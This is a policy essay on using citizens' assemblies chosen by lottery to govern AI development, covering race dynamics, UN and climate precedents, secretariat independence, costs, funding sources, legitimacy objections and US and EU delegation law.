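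Landemore and Tang think the solution is assurance rather than a world government because they see the AI race as a stag hunt, in which each side will hold back if it has good reason to believe the other is holding back too. In the more familiar prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so someone has to force them to stop.

The argument depends on the 3 in the bottom row. Suppose winning the race alone is worth 6 if all goes well and 0 if it ends in disaster. With a 50% chance of disaster, racing alone is worth 3, and the game is a stag hunt. With a 10% chance, it is worth 5.4, which is more than the 4 from a shared slowdown, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If A then had proof that B had slowed down, A would have reason to speed up. Trust alone would no longer be enough to prevent this, though A might still hold back if B could quickly detect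 the change and start racing again.

The severity of a disaster also matters. If it scored −60 instead of 0, because it might kill everyone, racing alone would be worth less than a shared slowdown once the chance of disaster exceeded about 3%. So Landemore and Tang are probably right about people who take extinction seriously, including many of those who run the companies, but probably wrong about a president who considers the danger a hoax. The race is a prisoner's dilemma for him, and evidence about AI risk would do more to change his choice than evidence about China.

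More players make assurance harder. With six developers and the same scores, each must believe there is at least a two-thirds chance that all five others will hold back. If their choices are independent, that requires about 92% confidence in each one. Inspectors would have to cover every serious competitor, since leaving one out could undo the trust among the rest.

### What a citizen witness could add

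Landemore and Tang call for verification and for a witness that every side finds credible. Outside evaluators could provide some of the verification, and the global assembly would be the witness.

The assembly's members would own no shares in an AI laboratory, and because they would be chosen by lottery, neither side could recruit them in advance. A verdict shared by Chinese and American members would be harder to dismiss as propaganda than a report from either government.

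The 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their medium-range missiles is a less encouraging precedent. Each country sent its own inspectors to the other's sites, and neither relied on a neutral public to judge whether the other had cheated. The American government would be reluctant to let 52 Chinese citizens read security evidence from American laboratories, and the Chinese government would have similar doubts about the American members. Chinese members might also find it dangerous to accuse their own government of cheating, and that government could object to the assembly's origins because Tang is an ambassador for Taiwan.

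A more realistic arrangement would separate inspection from oversight. Joint teams of inspectors, including Americans and Chinese, could check how much computing power developers were using and what they were training. The assembly could set the limits that the inspectors applied, question them in public, and announce when a company or government had refused them entry. Members could judge whether inspectors had been obstructed without understanding how AI systems are trained. They would vote by secret ballot and publish only a collective verdict, which would give some protection to members from authoritarian countries.

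The assembly would also have to decide what "pace" means. According to SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang told a Japanese television programme in September 2026 that AI's activities must be verifiable but not everything needs to slow down. Tang compared AI tools to vehicles ranging from bicycles to rockets. In Tang's view, translation is known to be safe and should speed up, while computing power meant for poorly understood systems should go to safe uses instead.

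Citizens could easily discuss Tang's distinction, and it is more attractive than a general halt. But the same frontier model may be used both to translate a letter and to break into a computer. The distinction therefore works best for small, specialised models, which Tang already recommends for everyday tasks. For general-purpose models, an assembly would need to limit both what developers may build and how people may use it.

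### What the global climate assemblies achieved

The climate assemblies are the only real test of whether a group chosen by lottery from around the world can work together. The 2021 Global Assembly completed its deliberations during the COVID-19 pandemic and presented a declaration at COP26, that year's UN climate conference. But it had no formal place in the negotiations, and governments had not promised to do anything with its conclusions.

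The organisers found a better link for their second assembly, on climate and food, which Davies says they developed with the government of Brazil, host of the COP30 conference in November 2025. The roughly 100 members spent more than 40 hours learning about the subject and then made policy recommendations. Local community assemblies are also supposed to feed into the central one, so a few thousand people might take part for every hundred members.

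The organisers also used COP30 to launch what Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* (2026) calls the first global citizens' track on climate governance. A track is a regular channel for feeding public deliberation into a series of international meetings. Neither climate assembly is known to have changed a negotiated text or a national law. The assemblies have shown, however, that organisers can recruit members on several continents, brief them in many languages and get agreement on a document.

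As host, Brazil could help a citizens' assembly reach COP30, but this support would be temporary because another country would run the next conference with other priorities. An AI assembly tied to a single summit would face the same problem, so it would need a role written into the rules for the whole summit series.

### The Citizens' Track at the United Nations

The campaign for a Citizens' Track on AI is seeking a place for citizens, mainly in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. This forum is open to all 193 member states and first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* quotes Secretary-General António Guterres as saying at the opening that an experiment was under way on societies "without a plan, and without consent", a remark that suited the campaign.

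In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies asks the leaders of international meetings to create "docking points", where officials would have to hear and consider the conclusions of public deliberations. Funders would pay for local assemblies and the institutions that connect them to global meetings, and practitioners would produce shared briefing material. The campaign's submission to the UN was more specific. The table compares its main requests with what is known to have happened.

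| Request | Result in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Exhibition space for the results of past public deliberations | A booth at the AI for Good expo, held in Geneva that week |
| Side events | A launch at the Geneva Graduate Institute on 7 July and a workshop on UN premises on 8 July |
| Speaking slots for people from earlier citizen panels | None known |
| Live video links between the Dialogue and citizens' groups elsewhere | None known |
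| Questions for assemblies around the world to discuss before the 2027 session | None known |
| A part for affected communities in checking whether promises are kept | None known |

Some of these requests would have cost the UN little. The campaign had a model for the video links in the UK People's Panel on AI, whose members questioned experts from the 2023 safety summit at a side event. A similar one-hour session in Geneva would have let officials hear from people outside the usual delegations without obliging anyone to agree.

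Most of the campaign's events ran alongside the official programme. Connected by Data and a dozen partners held the launch at a university institute (Connected by Data, 2026). The UN workshop took place the day after the Dialogue closed (Davies, 2026, *Citizens' Track on AI Governance*). According to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the campaign's session was part of a separate day for companies, researchers and civil society.

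Citizens' assemblies received little official recognition at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists the meeting's recurring themes, which included gaps between rich and poor countries, human rights, child protection and cooperation with outside groups, but not citizens' assemblies. The list also included "multistakeholder engagement", but that term usually refers to organisations with staff in Geneva, not people chosen by lottery.

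This was partly because the organisers had published the agenda before the campaign submitted its requests, so the campaign could hope for only small additions that year. It has better chances in 2027, when the Dialogue meets in New York in May and Geneva hosts the next AI summit. For those meetings, it wants citizens to have a say before the agenda is set, a global assembly to have slots in the main programme, and a public record to show how citizens' contributions affected the discussion.

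Since July the campaign has concentrated on work that does not need the UN's permission. Citizens' Track on AI lists about 30 supporting organisations and held workshops in September, online and in the United States, on a toolkit for community assemblies. Connected by Data distinguishes short community conversations, longer community assemblies and formal citizens' assemblies, which differ in how organisers recruit people and how much preparation each format needs. These differences matter when combining results, because fifty community conversations can show what worries people but are not equivalent to one carefully drawn national sample.

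Even complete success at the UN would have limited effect. The Dialogue lets governments discuss AI, but it cannot license a model or fine a company, and its main product in July was a summary by the co-chairs. A global assembly attached to it would be heard by ministers, some of whom do have such powers at home. The campaign should therefore ask individual governments to promise to reply to the assembly, as well as asking the UN to let it speak.

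### The localist objection

Some of the strongest supporters of citizens' assemblies doubt that a global one is worth the effort. In a January 2025 paper for DemocracyNext, Stefaan Verhulst and Claudia Chwalisz argued for local and regional participation instead. According to DemocracyNext's summary, they object that there is "no public authority with teeth" at the global level. They propose holding assemblies in cities and regions and on EU policy, training people to run them, and giving communities more control over data.

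They have a good point about power. The table shows where each body's conclusions would go and who could make anyone follow them.

| Proposal | Where its conclusions would go | Who could enforce them |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | An expert body that writes standards | States that control chips, regulators and public shareholders, if they agreed to |
| Landemore's three tiers | Companies, governments and the UN | Nobody directly, though states could withhold chips or research |
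| Citizens' Track | The UN Dialogue and AI summits | Nobody, unless a government adopted them at home |
| An EU citizens' assembly | The European Commission and legislators | The Commission, once the conclusions were in EU law |

Landemore would reply that an unenforceable text can still influence governments and companies. One Project would answer that national governments can enforce it, as they do most international agreements. Both replies are sound, but they concern what governments might do once persuaded, whereas an assembly in a city that buys AI for its own schools can get a result this year.

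The localists' proposals have limited reach. A city assembly can decide whether the council uses facial recognition, but it can't control how fast a company in California trains its next model. Each country also has a reason to regulate its own developers lightly, because it gets much of the profit while the risk spreads across the world. Thirty well-run national assemblies could each conclude that their country should not be the one to slow down. This is the stag hunt again, and people are more likely to notice it if they meet members from the other countries.

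The two approaches are less opposed than the paper suggests. The Data Tank, one of the organisations named on its title page, also supports the Citizens' Track, and Landemore's third tier starts with local and national assemblies. The practical disagreement is about where to put money and effort over the next few years, and the localists have the better case. A permanent assembly on EU policy could advise on rules for every model that companies sell in Europe, including American and Chinese ones, although it would have less influence over models that a San Francisco laboratory keeps for internal use.

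Organisers could start building the global part at the same time by having assemblies in several countries consider the same question in the same month. Each government would promise in advance to reply to its own assembly, and a few members of each assembly would then meet to compare conclusions. If assemblies in Europe, India and Brazil independently set similar limits on self-copying AI, their governments would have a common position to take to Washington and Beijing. If the assemblies disagreed, it would be better to learn that before building a global institution on the assumption that humanity has a shared view.

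## Funding, staffing and independence

A citizen body's permanent staff, or secretariat, run the lottery, choose speakers, prepare evidence and follow up recommendations. They work full time, while members take part on some weekends a year. Rotating the members increases the secretariat's influence, because a member may leave after 18 months while an organiser may stay for ten years.

The Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), an advisory chamber of unions, employers and associations, was in charge of France's convention on end-of-life care, held from December 2022 to April 2023. The French Sénat found in a 2023 review that four private firms supplied 22 of the 27 people who ran each session. A team from those firms also wrote a preliminary draft of the final report, and many convention members complained that they had too small a part in the writing. The firms' only check on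 neutrality was to ask their staff to declare any relevant commitments. In surveys, 92% of members were satisfied with the facilitation, though they would probably also have been satisfied if a facilitator had steered them skilfully.

In *La participation citoyenne au Conseil économique, social et environnemental (CESE)*, Bilhac (2023) recommended stronger guarantees of independence and having CESE's own employees take over facilitation. Jane Suiter, who helped organise Ireland's assemblies, had warned the French that contractors might sell them complicated procedures to make themselves indispensable. Permanent employees have less reason to do that, but they depend on their employer.

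### Where outsiders could steer the body

| Stage | How someone could use it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A ministry asks how to spread AI faster, not whether to | A separate oversight board approves the wording, and members can amend it |
| Experts | A company gets its allies onto the list of speakers | Opposing sides each name experts, and members can call others |
| Briefing | A campaign group supplies the only summary of a danger | Staff publish all materials, with their authors and funders |
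| Drafting | Staff soften a recommendation that would annoy the sponsor | Members vote on the text, and staff publish earlier drafts |
| Contact with members | A lobbyist befriends a few influential members | No private contact on the subject, and a public log of messages |
| Staff careers | An adviser hopes for a job at an AI company | Declared interests and a waiting period before taking such a job |

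DemocracyNext's *Before the assembly*, a guide for organisers, recommends the usual arrangement, in which an outside operator runs the assembly independently of the authority that commissioned it. But a project team that includes the authority's representatives appoints the group that prepares the evidence. A ministry that promotes AI could therefore help choose the people who explain AI to the members. For permanent assemblies, the guide allows an independent secretariat inside the commissioning institution to replace the outside operator, which makes the oversight board more important.

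That board has to be independent as well. Members of France's national commission on public debate were originally going to be guarantors of the end-of-life convention. They fell out with its governance committee at their first working meeting, and CESE replaced them with international guarantors appointed by its own president. For the earlier climate convention, CESE's president had shared the appointments with the heads of both houses of parliament. The older method is better because overseers have little power over an organiser that can replace them after a disagreement.

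At the 2025 convention on children's daily schedules, anyone could report a problem to the guarantors, who passed it to the governance committee with their recommendations, according to CESE. CESE's press pack notes that the committee included members of the end-of-life convention, who would have known from experience how such a committee's decisions affect participants. But CESE members held six of the 14 seats (Assemblée nationale, 2025), more than the one-third limit Bilhac had proposed. An AI oversight board should also be able to postpone a vote until the secretariat has corrected a misleading briefing.

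Letting opposing sides name experts works best when there are two sides. On frontier AI, a developer and a group that wants to halt development would be obvious choices, but a hospital that needs better diagnostic tools might agree with neither. Members can fill such gaps by calling their own witnesses if they know whom to ask, so the secretariat should give them a list of everyone it considered, including those it did not select.

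Assemblies usually protect members from lobbying by keeping their names private. *How much does a citizens' assembly cost?*, by the British participation charity Involve, compares this to the protection of jurors' identities. Keeping names private is harder for a standing council whose members question ministers in public for 18 months. Companies, campaigners and officials should instead have to send anything they want members to read through the secretariat, which would publish it. The rule should also cover ministers, since a friendly call from a minister's office can be as persuasive as one from a company.

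### Whether organisers change the outcome

Giraudet's team found that the French climate convention's steering bodies contributed significantly to the proposals but left members free to choose. CESE commissioned CRÉDOC, a French research institute, to evaluate the end-of-life convention. CRÉDOC watched sessions, interviewed people and surveyed members, and reached a similarly favourable view.

In an experiment described in *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (2013), Paolo Spada and James Vreeland had some moderators add their own comments to group discussions instead of staying neutral. This significantly affected what participants thought and did. Trained facilitators in a real assembly would seldom be so blunt, but they have months to exert a milder influence.

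Observers can notice pressure on members, but they can't tell what the members would have proposed with different staff. A citizen body overseeing AI could find out by giving its first question to two panels, each with its own staff and separately chosen experts, and comparing their recommendations.

Supporters of citizen bodies can reply that expert regulators face the same pressures but don't have a rotating membership to limit them. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to acquire the regulation they want. Officials also often move to companies they used to oversee. Scott Gottlieb joined the board of the drug company Pfizer less than three months after he stopped running the US Food and Drug Administration in 2019. That doesn't mean the prospect of a board seat influenced his decisions, but a citizen member who returns to an unrelated job is less likely to face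 questions about such influence.

This defends the members well, but it doesn't cover the secretariat, whose staff have careers like those of regulators. Davies writes that public participation increases "resilience to capture", which seems right only if somebody also watches the staff. Members could help by appointing the head of the secretariat for a single fixed term, with the power to dismiss them by a two-thirds vote. Bilhac suggests that each group of members leave a memo for the next, which would give new members an independent account of the staff.

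### What assemblies have cost

The Sénat's figures allow a rough comparison of the cost per member.

| Assembly | Members | Total | Per member | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French climate convention, 2019–20 | 150 | €5.9 million | €39,300 | The whole convention, including €2.1 million for facilitation |
| French end-of-life convention, 2022–23 | 185 | €4.7 million | €25,400 | 27 days, including €1.5 million for travel, hotels and meals and €1.4 million for facilitation |
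| Bundestag assemblies, planned from 2023 | 160 | €3 million | €18,800 | A forecast for each assembly |
| Grenoble climate convention, 2022 | 150 | €0.5 million | €3,300 | Five sessions, including €212,000 for facilitation and about €40,000 for the lottery |

Grenoble was cheap largely because its members lived nearby and 30 local officials volunteered to help. In Britain, Involve puts the cost of an assembly of 50 to 250 people at £150,000 to £750,000. That is £3,000 per member at both ends of the range, if the smallest assembly costs the least and the largest costs the most. Involve's *Frequently asked questions* suggests £20,000 to £30,000 in participant costs for a local assembly of 50 people meeting for 32 hours, including about £75 a day for each member.

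Early cost estimates can be much too low. CESE expected the end-of-life convention to cost €3.05 million, but it cost 54% more. About 100 CESE employees, two-thirds of its workforce, also helped at some point. A new AI body would have no host institution to lend it staff.

### A yearly budget for a national AI assembly

Suppose a country sets up a standing assembly of 100 members who meet for 24 days a year, in eight three-day sessions that include training for new members. The travel and facilitation rates in the table are the end-of-life convention's costs divided by its 185 members and 27 days. The other rates are assumptions, which a sponsor could replace with local prices.

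| Item | Calculation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Members' pay | 100 members × 24 days × €150 | €360,000 |
| Travel, hotels and meals | 100 × 24 × €300 | €720,000 |
| Facilitation | 100 × 24 × €280 | €672,000 |
| Childcare, interpreting and other support | 100 × 24 × €25 | €60,000 |
| Secretariat | 9 staff × €80,000 | €720,000 |
| AI engineers on the staff | 3 × €160,000 | €480,000 |
| Outside experts | 200 days × €1,000 | €200,000 |
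| Lotteries for new members | 2 × €60,000 | €120,000 |
| Venue, recording and website | 24 days × €10,000 | €240,000 |
| Oversight board and evaluation | Fixed sum | €150,000 |
| Reserve for overruns | 10% of the items above | €372,200 |
| **Total** | | **€4,094,200** |

This comes to about €41,000 per member, slightly more than the French climate convention cost per member. An overrun as large as CESE's would raise the total cost to about €5.7 million.

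The pay of €150 a day is nearly twice the roughly €80 that French members receive, but less than Britain's fertility regulator pays its members. Bilhac also notes that French members, unlike jurors, have to negotiate time off with their employers. Higher pay doesn't solve that problem, so the law that creates the assembly should give members a right to time off work.

Halving the membership from 100 to 50 would cut costs by only about a quarter, because the smaller assembly would need almost as many staff, engineers and experts. Moving eight of the 24 days online would save up to €320,000 on travel and venues, but members would lose the conversations over meals in which people who disagree get to know each other. Cutting the three engineers would not be worth the savings, since the assembly would then rely on AI companies for technical advice. Each engineer would cost €160,000, including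 employer's costs, but would probably have turned down a much better offer from those companies to take the job.

### Who pays and who can stop paying

| Source of money | Who can cut it off | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation | Parliament, in any budget | CESE and the Danish Board of Technology |
| Levy on AI developers | Legislators, or officials who control the account | Clinic fees, which supply most of the income of Britain's fertility regulator |
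| Endowment | Nobody from year to year, but the founder can refuse to add more | Meta's trust for its Oversight Board |
| Philanthropy | The foundation, when a grant ends | The UK's 2020 climate assembly |
| Direct company payment | The company, unless a contract prevents it | Meta's Community Forums |

A yearly appropriation is the most democratic source of funding, since elected representatives approve it, but it is the easiest to lose. Denmark ended the Danish Board of Technology's grant before it repealed the law that established the Board. In France, the Rassemblement National wants to abolish CESE, but that would require changing the constitution, so an amendment in the Assemblée nationale proposed cutting its funding by €6.3 million in the meantime.

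Other French lawmakers had more success in November 2025, when a committee adopted a cut of €5 million from CESE's planned €34.1 million. The sponsors, Kasbarian, Rodwell and colleagues (2025), argued in *Amendement n° II-CF2064* that CESE mostly chose its own subjects, which they took as a sign that the authorities placed little value on its opinions. The Senate also adopted a €5 million cut, and an attempt to reverse it failed in January 2026 (Coquerel (2026), in *Amendement n° CF2318*). Opponents can thus cite a citizen body's right to choose its subjects as evidence that nobody requested its work.

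A year with little activity also puts funding at risk. Another amendment in the Assemblée nationale proposed a €10 million cut, partly because CESE had no citizens' convention planned for 2026. A standing AI assembly would be easier to defend if it published its accounts, which CESE had not done by 2025.

A levy would make the companies that create the risk pay for public oversight of it. A levy of 0.01% of revenue would cover the budget if developers' combined revenue were €41 billion. It would be better to set the budget first and divide the cost among developers, because funding tied to revenue would give the assembly a financial interest in the industry's growth. If the assembly then voted to slow AI development, it might reduce its own funding and have to dismiss some of its staff.

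Legislators would also have to let the assembly spend the levy without yearly approval. Even that may not secure its funding. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of from Congress, but in February 2025 its acting director told the Fed that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. The levy should therefore reach the assembly automatically, without a request from a political appointee.

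An endowment would free the assembly from yearly budget fights. If it spent 4% of the fund each year, it would need a fund of about €102 million to cover €4.1 million a year. A large AI company could afford that, as Meta's trust for the Oversight Board shows. But a badly run assembly with a guaranteed income would be hard to correct, so lawmakers should require an independent review every few years and keep the power to replace the trustees for misconduct.

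Philanthropy is useful for a pilot. New America's *Dollars for Democracy* reports that the city of Fort Collins, Colorado, budgeted $150,000 for an assembly, while private money, volunteered staff time and help from nonprofits brought its total value to nearly $500,000. But foundations have their own aims. The House of Commons paid only about £120,000 towards the UK climate assembly, and much of the rest came from the European Climate Foundation, which exists to promote action on climate change. An AI assembly that relied on a foundation worried about human extinction would face the same suspicion of bias, even if the funder never interfered. To reduce that suspicion, the assembly could accept no more than a tenth of its budget from any one foundation and publish the grant agreements.

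Direct payment by AI companies is the most contentious source of funding. Connected by Data's 2024 report on global deliberation records a disagreement over whether to accept industry money at all. The argument for accepting it is mainly practical, because companies have plenty of money and a global assembly has no taxpayers to fund it. The argument against is that staff who hope for another grant may avoid awkward questions without anyone telling them to.

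Help in kind raises the same difficulty. France's national railway, SNCF, covered 75% of the price of train tickets for the climate convention because the subject related to its business. The convention was discussing transport, and rail stood to gain from limits on flying and driving, though nobody has accused SNCF of buying influence. The end-of-life convention had no such discount, and the cost of looking after its members rose by €0.68 million. Bilhac recommends more partnerships of this kind to save money. For an AI assembly, the equivalent might be free computing from a cloud company that also develops frontier models, and the assembly should pay for its own computing instead.

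A compulsory levy is probably the best answer to the dispute over industry money, because companies would pay without choosing the recipient, the subject or the amount. The assembly should also build up a reserve equal to a year's spending. If a government stopped the levy, the reserve could pay the staff while members finished their current work and argued publicly for the levy to be restored.

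## Objections to giving citizens chosen by lot lasting power

A guaranteed levy and a year's reserve would make a citizen body hard to abolish. Some critics would see that as a fault because they think people chosen by lottery should not hold lasting power.

### Nobody can vote the members out

The political theorists Cristina Lafont and Nadia Urbinati compare elected politicians with people drawn by lottery in *Why Citizens' Assemblies should not have Decision-making Power*. A politician who ignores the voters can lose the next election, whereas a member drawn by lottery has made no promises, acts on her own judgment and leaves at the end of her term whatever she decided. Everyone else, they argue, has to "blindly defer" to her.

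Lafont and Urbinati add that the panel and the public will predictably disagree, because only the members deliberate. Suppose 45% of a country, and 45 of an assembly's 100 members, want companies to need a licence to train frontier models. After four weekends of hearing evidence, 70 members want the licence, but public opinion has not changed. Supporters would say that the country would think the same as the assembly if everyone heard that evidence. But voters who weren't there would have to trust the members about this, and what the members learned has made their views less representative of the public's. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, argues that letting such panels make decisions would reduce the legitimacy of the whole political system.

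The two theorists were answering Nicolaidis, in *Representing European citizens*. Nicolaidis wants a permanent European citizens' assembly that works alongside the European Parliament and is not subordinate to it. They object that when the two disagreed, either the Parliament would prevail and the assembly would be only an adviser, or a few hundred people would overrule the representatives whom millions had elected.

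Landemore defends the opposite view in *Open Democracy* (2020). She thinks representation is democratic when everyone has an equal chance to be a representative, and that elections fail this test because they favour people with money, confidence or connections. The public would still have to authorise the system, but could do so by voting for the assembly as an institution, without choosing its members. Citizens outside the assembly could propose laws and demand referendums on laws they disliked. Elections are also a weak check on any single decision, since a voter who likes a president's tax policy but dislikes his AI policy has only one vote to judge both.

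An equal chance of being chosen is worth more in a small place than in a large one. Ostbelgien, a region of 77,000 people, now plans five 30-person panels per five-year parliamentary term. That makes 1,800 seats over 60 years, so a resident has very roughly a 1 in 40 chance of serving at some point. Frazier's AI constitution council would have 3,000 seats over the same period for about 270 million American adults, or a chance of about 1 in 90,000. An American who disliked the council's choices would take little comfort in such a small chance of serving on it.

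Nicolaidis argues that an assembly can be accountable as a body even if voters cannot hold its members accountable individually. That requires someone who can impose consequences on it, most obviously a parliament that can overrule the assembly or rewrite its founding law.

The objection therefore defeats AIRA, the proposed citizen-run regulator, and it would defeat GAIA if governments gave its assemblies final authority, because no elected body could reverse their decisions. It is weaker against a national release panel. Nobody can vote out the officials who approve new drugs, and most people accept this because legislators wrote the standards and can change them. A panel that applied a legal risk limit to each new model would be in a similar position. One that chose the limit itself would be harder to defend unless the legislature then voted on its choice. The objection would not apply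 to the standing assembly that the University of Edinburgh recommends, which would only make recommendations.

Another option, between advising and overruling, is the power to delay. Britain's unelected House of Lords can delay most bills by about a year but cannot stop them. A citizen assembly could similarly have the power to delay a release for three months unless the legislature voted to let it go ahead. Elected politicians would still have the final say, but they would have to exercise it in a public vote.

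Lafont and Urbinati would drop the permanent assembly and use temporary ones to prepare wider decisions. Civil society groups would collect a small number of signatures for a proposal, and assemblies across Europe would improve and rank the proposals. Parliaments would then have to debate them, or voters would decide in a referendum. This would give the wider public a role, and Lafont and Urbinati blame the lack of one for public indifference to existing panels. Nicolaidis would keep her assembly permanent but also likes the idea of letting it write referendum questions, much as a council chosen by lottery prepared business for the popular assembly in ancient Athens.

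Either version could handle a lasting question, such as whether to license the training of frontier models, but would be too slow for a decision about a single model. Organised groups would probably supply most of the proposals, since residents of Ostbelgien rarely managed to collect enough signatures for their own proposals.

### Parliaments, unions and campaign groups

Carnegie UK's *Poll reveals politicians’ attitudes toward initiatives like citizens’ juries* reports that 45% of the British MPs surveyed worried that citizens' juries and similar methods could duplicate the work of elected representatives. Many politicians also doubted that governments and parliaments had the capacity to act on a panel's findings. The second worry is more practical, given that five years of panels overloaded the staff in Ostbelgien.

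Politicians may also like a panel because it lets them put off a decision. Some members of the Irish parliament called the 2016 assembly, which dealt with abortion, a delaying tactic. Voters removed the abortion ban 19 months after the assembly first met, so the delay was short. But a minister with a standing assembly on AI could refer every awkward question to it and decline to comment until it reported. Elstub and Khoban's *Citizens' assemblies* lists co-option by public authorities and the exclusion of most of the public among six prominent criticisms of these bodies.

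A deadline is the best protection against using the assembly to delay decisions. If parliament had to vote on each recommendation within 60 days, referring a question to the assembly would bring the decision closer. MPs who fear duplication would probably object even more to this deadline, since the assembly would take up part of their timetable.

Unions and campaign groups have more to lose from a standing assembly than parliaments do. Nicolaidis concedes that they will find an assembly "irrelevant at best and threatening at worst" if it fails to engage with their campaigns. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days and won limits on how Hollywood studios use AI. A citizens' assembly cannot strike, and few of its members would have to work under the rules they proposed. A government that treated 100 randomly chosen people as the voice of the public on AI at work would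 have an excuse to stop listening to the workers concerned.

Nicolaidis suggests including politicians and representatives of civil society as members. Practised speakers could then dominate, which is also a risk in the mixed committees in Brussels. It would be safer to let unions and campaign groups propose subjects and give evidence, but allow only the members chosen by lottery to vote. The founding law should also state that consulting the assembly does not satisfy any existing duty to consult a union. With those two rules, the objection would apply mainly to panels that a ministry convenes in place of other consultation.

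### When members become insiders

Members who oversee frontier AI have to learn the subject, which makes them less like the public they were drawn from. After two years of hearings, a bus driver may know the evaluators by their first names and no longer be startled by a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster. She will ask better questions than in her first month but be a poorer guide to how other bus drivers would react.

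In *Sortition, Rotation, and Mandate* (2018), David Owen and Graham Smith criticise plans for legislatures whose randomly chosen members would serve long terms. Such terms would give lobbyists more time to influence members and could let a few confident people dominate the rest. Owen and Smith would keep a large pool of citizens and draw a new group from it for each task, as Athens did with its juries.

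Some evidence from courts suggests that experienced decision-makers judge cases differently from novices. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal jury trials. The judges agreed with the jury about three-quarters of the time, and in most of the other cases the jury was more lenient. Judges sometimes knew things that the jury had not heard, so experience explains only part of the gap.

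Faster rotation also has a drawback. Another essay in GLOBALCIT's *Representing European citizens*, the debate that Nicolaidis opened, warns that people who are not professional politicians may be more susceptible to lobbyists and conspiracy theorists because they lack general information. Members who served only three months would leave before they had learned enough to fix this.

Among the AI designs, this objection applies most strongly to the trained pool for release decisions. If 100 people reviewed all of Google's models, each would hear about seven cases a year, or 14 in a two-year term, which would make them something like part-time judges. Limiting each member to four cases a term would require a pool of 360. Ostbelgien avoids most of this problem by having experienced citizens choose the subject and newcomers write the recommendations.

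A standing body could also test itself by giving one case a year to both its own members and a newly drawn panel. If the newcomers refused a model that the veterans had approved, the secretariat could ask both groups why. It might find that the veterans had spotted a weak argument or had got used to the risk.

### What American and European law would allow

A U.S. president could create an advisory citizen panel on AI without Congress, but a later president could let it lapse. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, an advisory committee normally expires after two years unless the government renews it or Congress provides otherwise.

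Binding power is much harder to grant. Congress has to give anyone who exercises delegated power an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it has even less freedom to delegate to private persons. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers set working hours for the rest. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it allowed a private company to help run a fund for telephone and internet subsidies because a federal agency made the final decisions. Citizens chosen by lottery would probably still need an agency above them, even though, unlike the coal producers, they would not be setting rules for their own competitors.

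The Constitution also requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint federal officers, meaning anyone who holds a continuing federal post and exercises significant authority. A lottery alone therefore could not fill such a post. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a senior official must be able to review the decisions of patent judges appointed by a department head.

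Permanence creates a legal problem. Jurors hold no office because they decide one case and leave, but a citizen with a two-year seat on a council that decides which AI models the government may buy probably would hold one. The commerce secretary could solve this by formally appointing the 100 people whom Frazier's lottery picked and keeping the right to overrule them. But the council would drop from about L4 to L2 on the scale of Ovadya and colleagues, because the government could veto its choices.

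Congress could also write a rule itself and let a citizen panel vote on whether it takes effect. It did something similar for tobacco. A 1935 law allowed compulsory federal inspection at a tobacco market only if two-thirds of the growers who voted were in favour, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *Currin v. Wallace* (1939). The precedent is not perfect, since the growers were voting on a rule for the markets where they sold their own crops.

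The European Union's main rule on delegation comes from *Meroni* (1958), a case about a scrap metal subsidy scheme. The Court of Justice held that the forerunner of the European Commission could not give broad discretion to the private bodies that ran the scheme. It could delegate only clearly defined executive powers, whose use a court could check against objective criteria. In 2014 the Court let an EU agency restrict the short selling of shares in emergencies, because legislation set narrow conditions for doing so.

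Under this rule, the EU could probably not let a citizen panel decide how much AI risk society should accept, because that is a broad political choice. Yet this is the question citizens are best suited to answer. The EU could more easily let a panel decide whether a model meets written criteria, a task that suits citizens less well. Nicolaidis herself resists calls to make her assembly's decisions binding, because no EU institution can make law alone.

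| Proposed power | US federal government | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Advice, with a duty on officials to reply | Lawful | Lawful |
| Setting a risk limit | Needs a guiding principle from Congress and probably review by a senior official | Probably unlawful unless the Commission or legislators adopt the limit themselves |
| Refusing a release | Needs review by a senior official, at least if the members hold standing seats | Possible if the law sets precise criteria and courts can check the decision |
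| Blocking a statute | Needs a constitutional amendment | Needs a treaty change |

A company could still use a contract to give a panel more power over the company's releases, as Meta did with its Oversight Board. American states have their own constitutions, so a state panel would face different limits.

### Whether people accept decisions they dislike

Pilet, Bol and colleagues (2023), in *Public support for deliberative citizens’ assemblies selected through sortition*, surveyed people in 15 Western European countries and found that support for citizens' assemblies depended partly on whether respondents hoped for a favourable outcome. King’s College London, where one of the researchers works, says the survey covered more than 15,000 adults and that the public does not seem familiar enough with what assemblies can offer.

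Research in Northern Ireland found that people supported letting a citizens' assembly make decisions even when they disagreed with its decision, although those with strong ideological views were less supportive. Elected politicians were willing to receive an assembly's recommendations but opposed giving it the power to decide.

Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, ran a survey experiment in Ireland in which a citizen panel made people more likely to consider a decision fair and to accept it when it went against them. The panel had this effect only when its recommendations became law. A government that sets up an AI assembly to make its policy more acceptable should therefore expect little help from one whose advice it ignores.

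In a later experiment with 1,308 people, Germann found that involving a panel could make a decision seem much more legitimate, but even minor biases in the panel's composition weakened this effect. This is a problem for any body that draws its members from the roughly 7% of people who volunteer.

The National Civic League's *Why Even the “Losers” Embraced the Outcome* describes research on an assembly of about 100 people in June 2023. Its members tended to accept the result even when their side lost a vote. But they had heard the arguments and voted themselves, and Lafont says everyone else lacks both of those opportunities.

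Participants in these experiments were never asked to give up something they already used. A panel that refused to approve a new chatbot would disappoint millions of customers at once, who might react more like people with strong ideological views.

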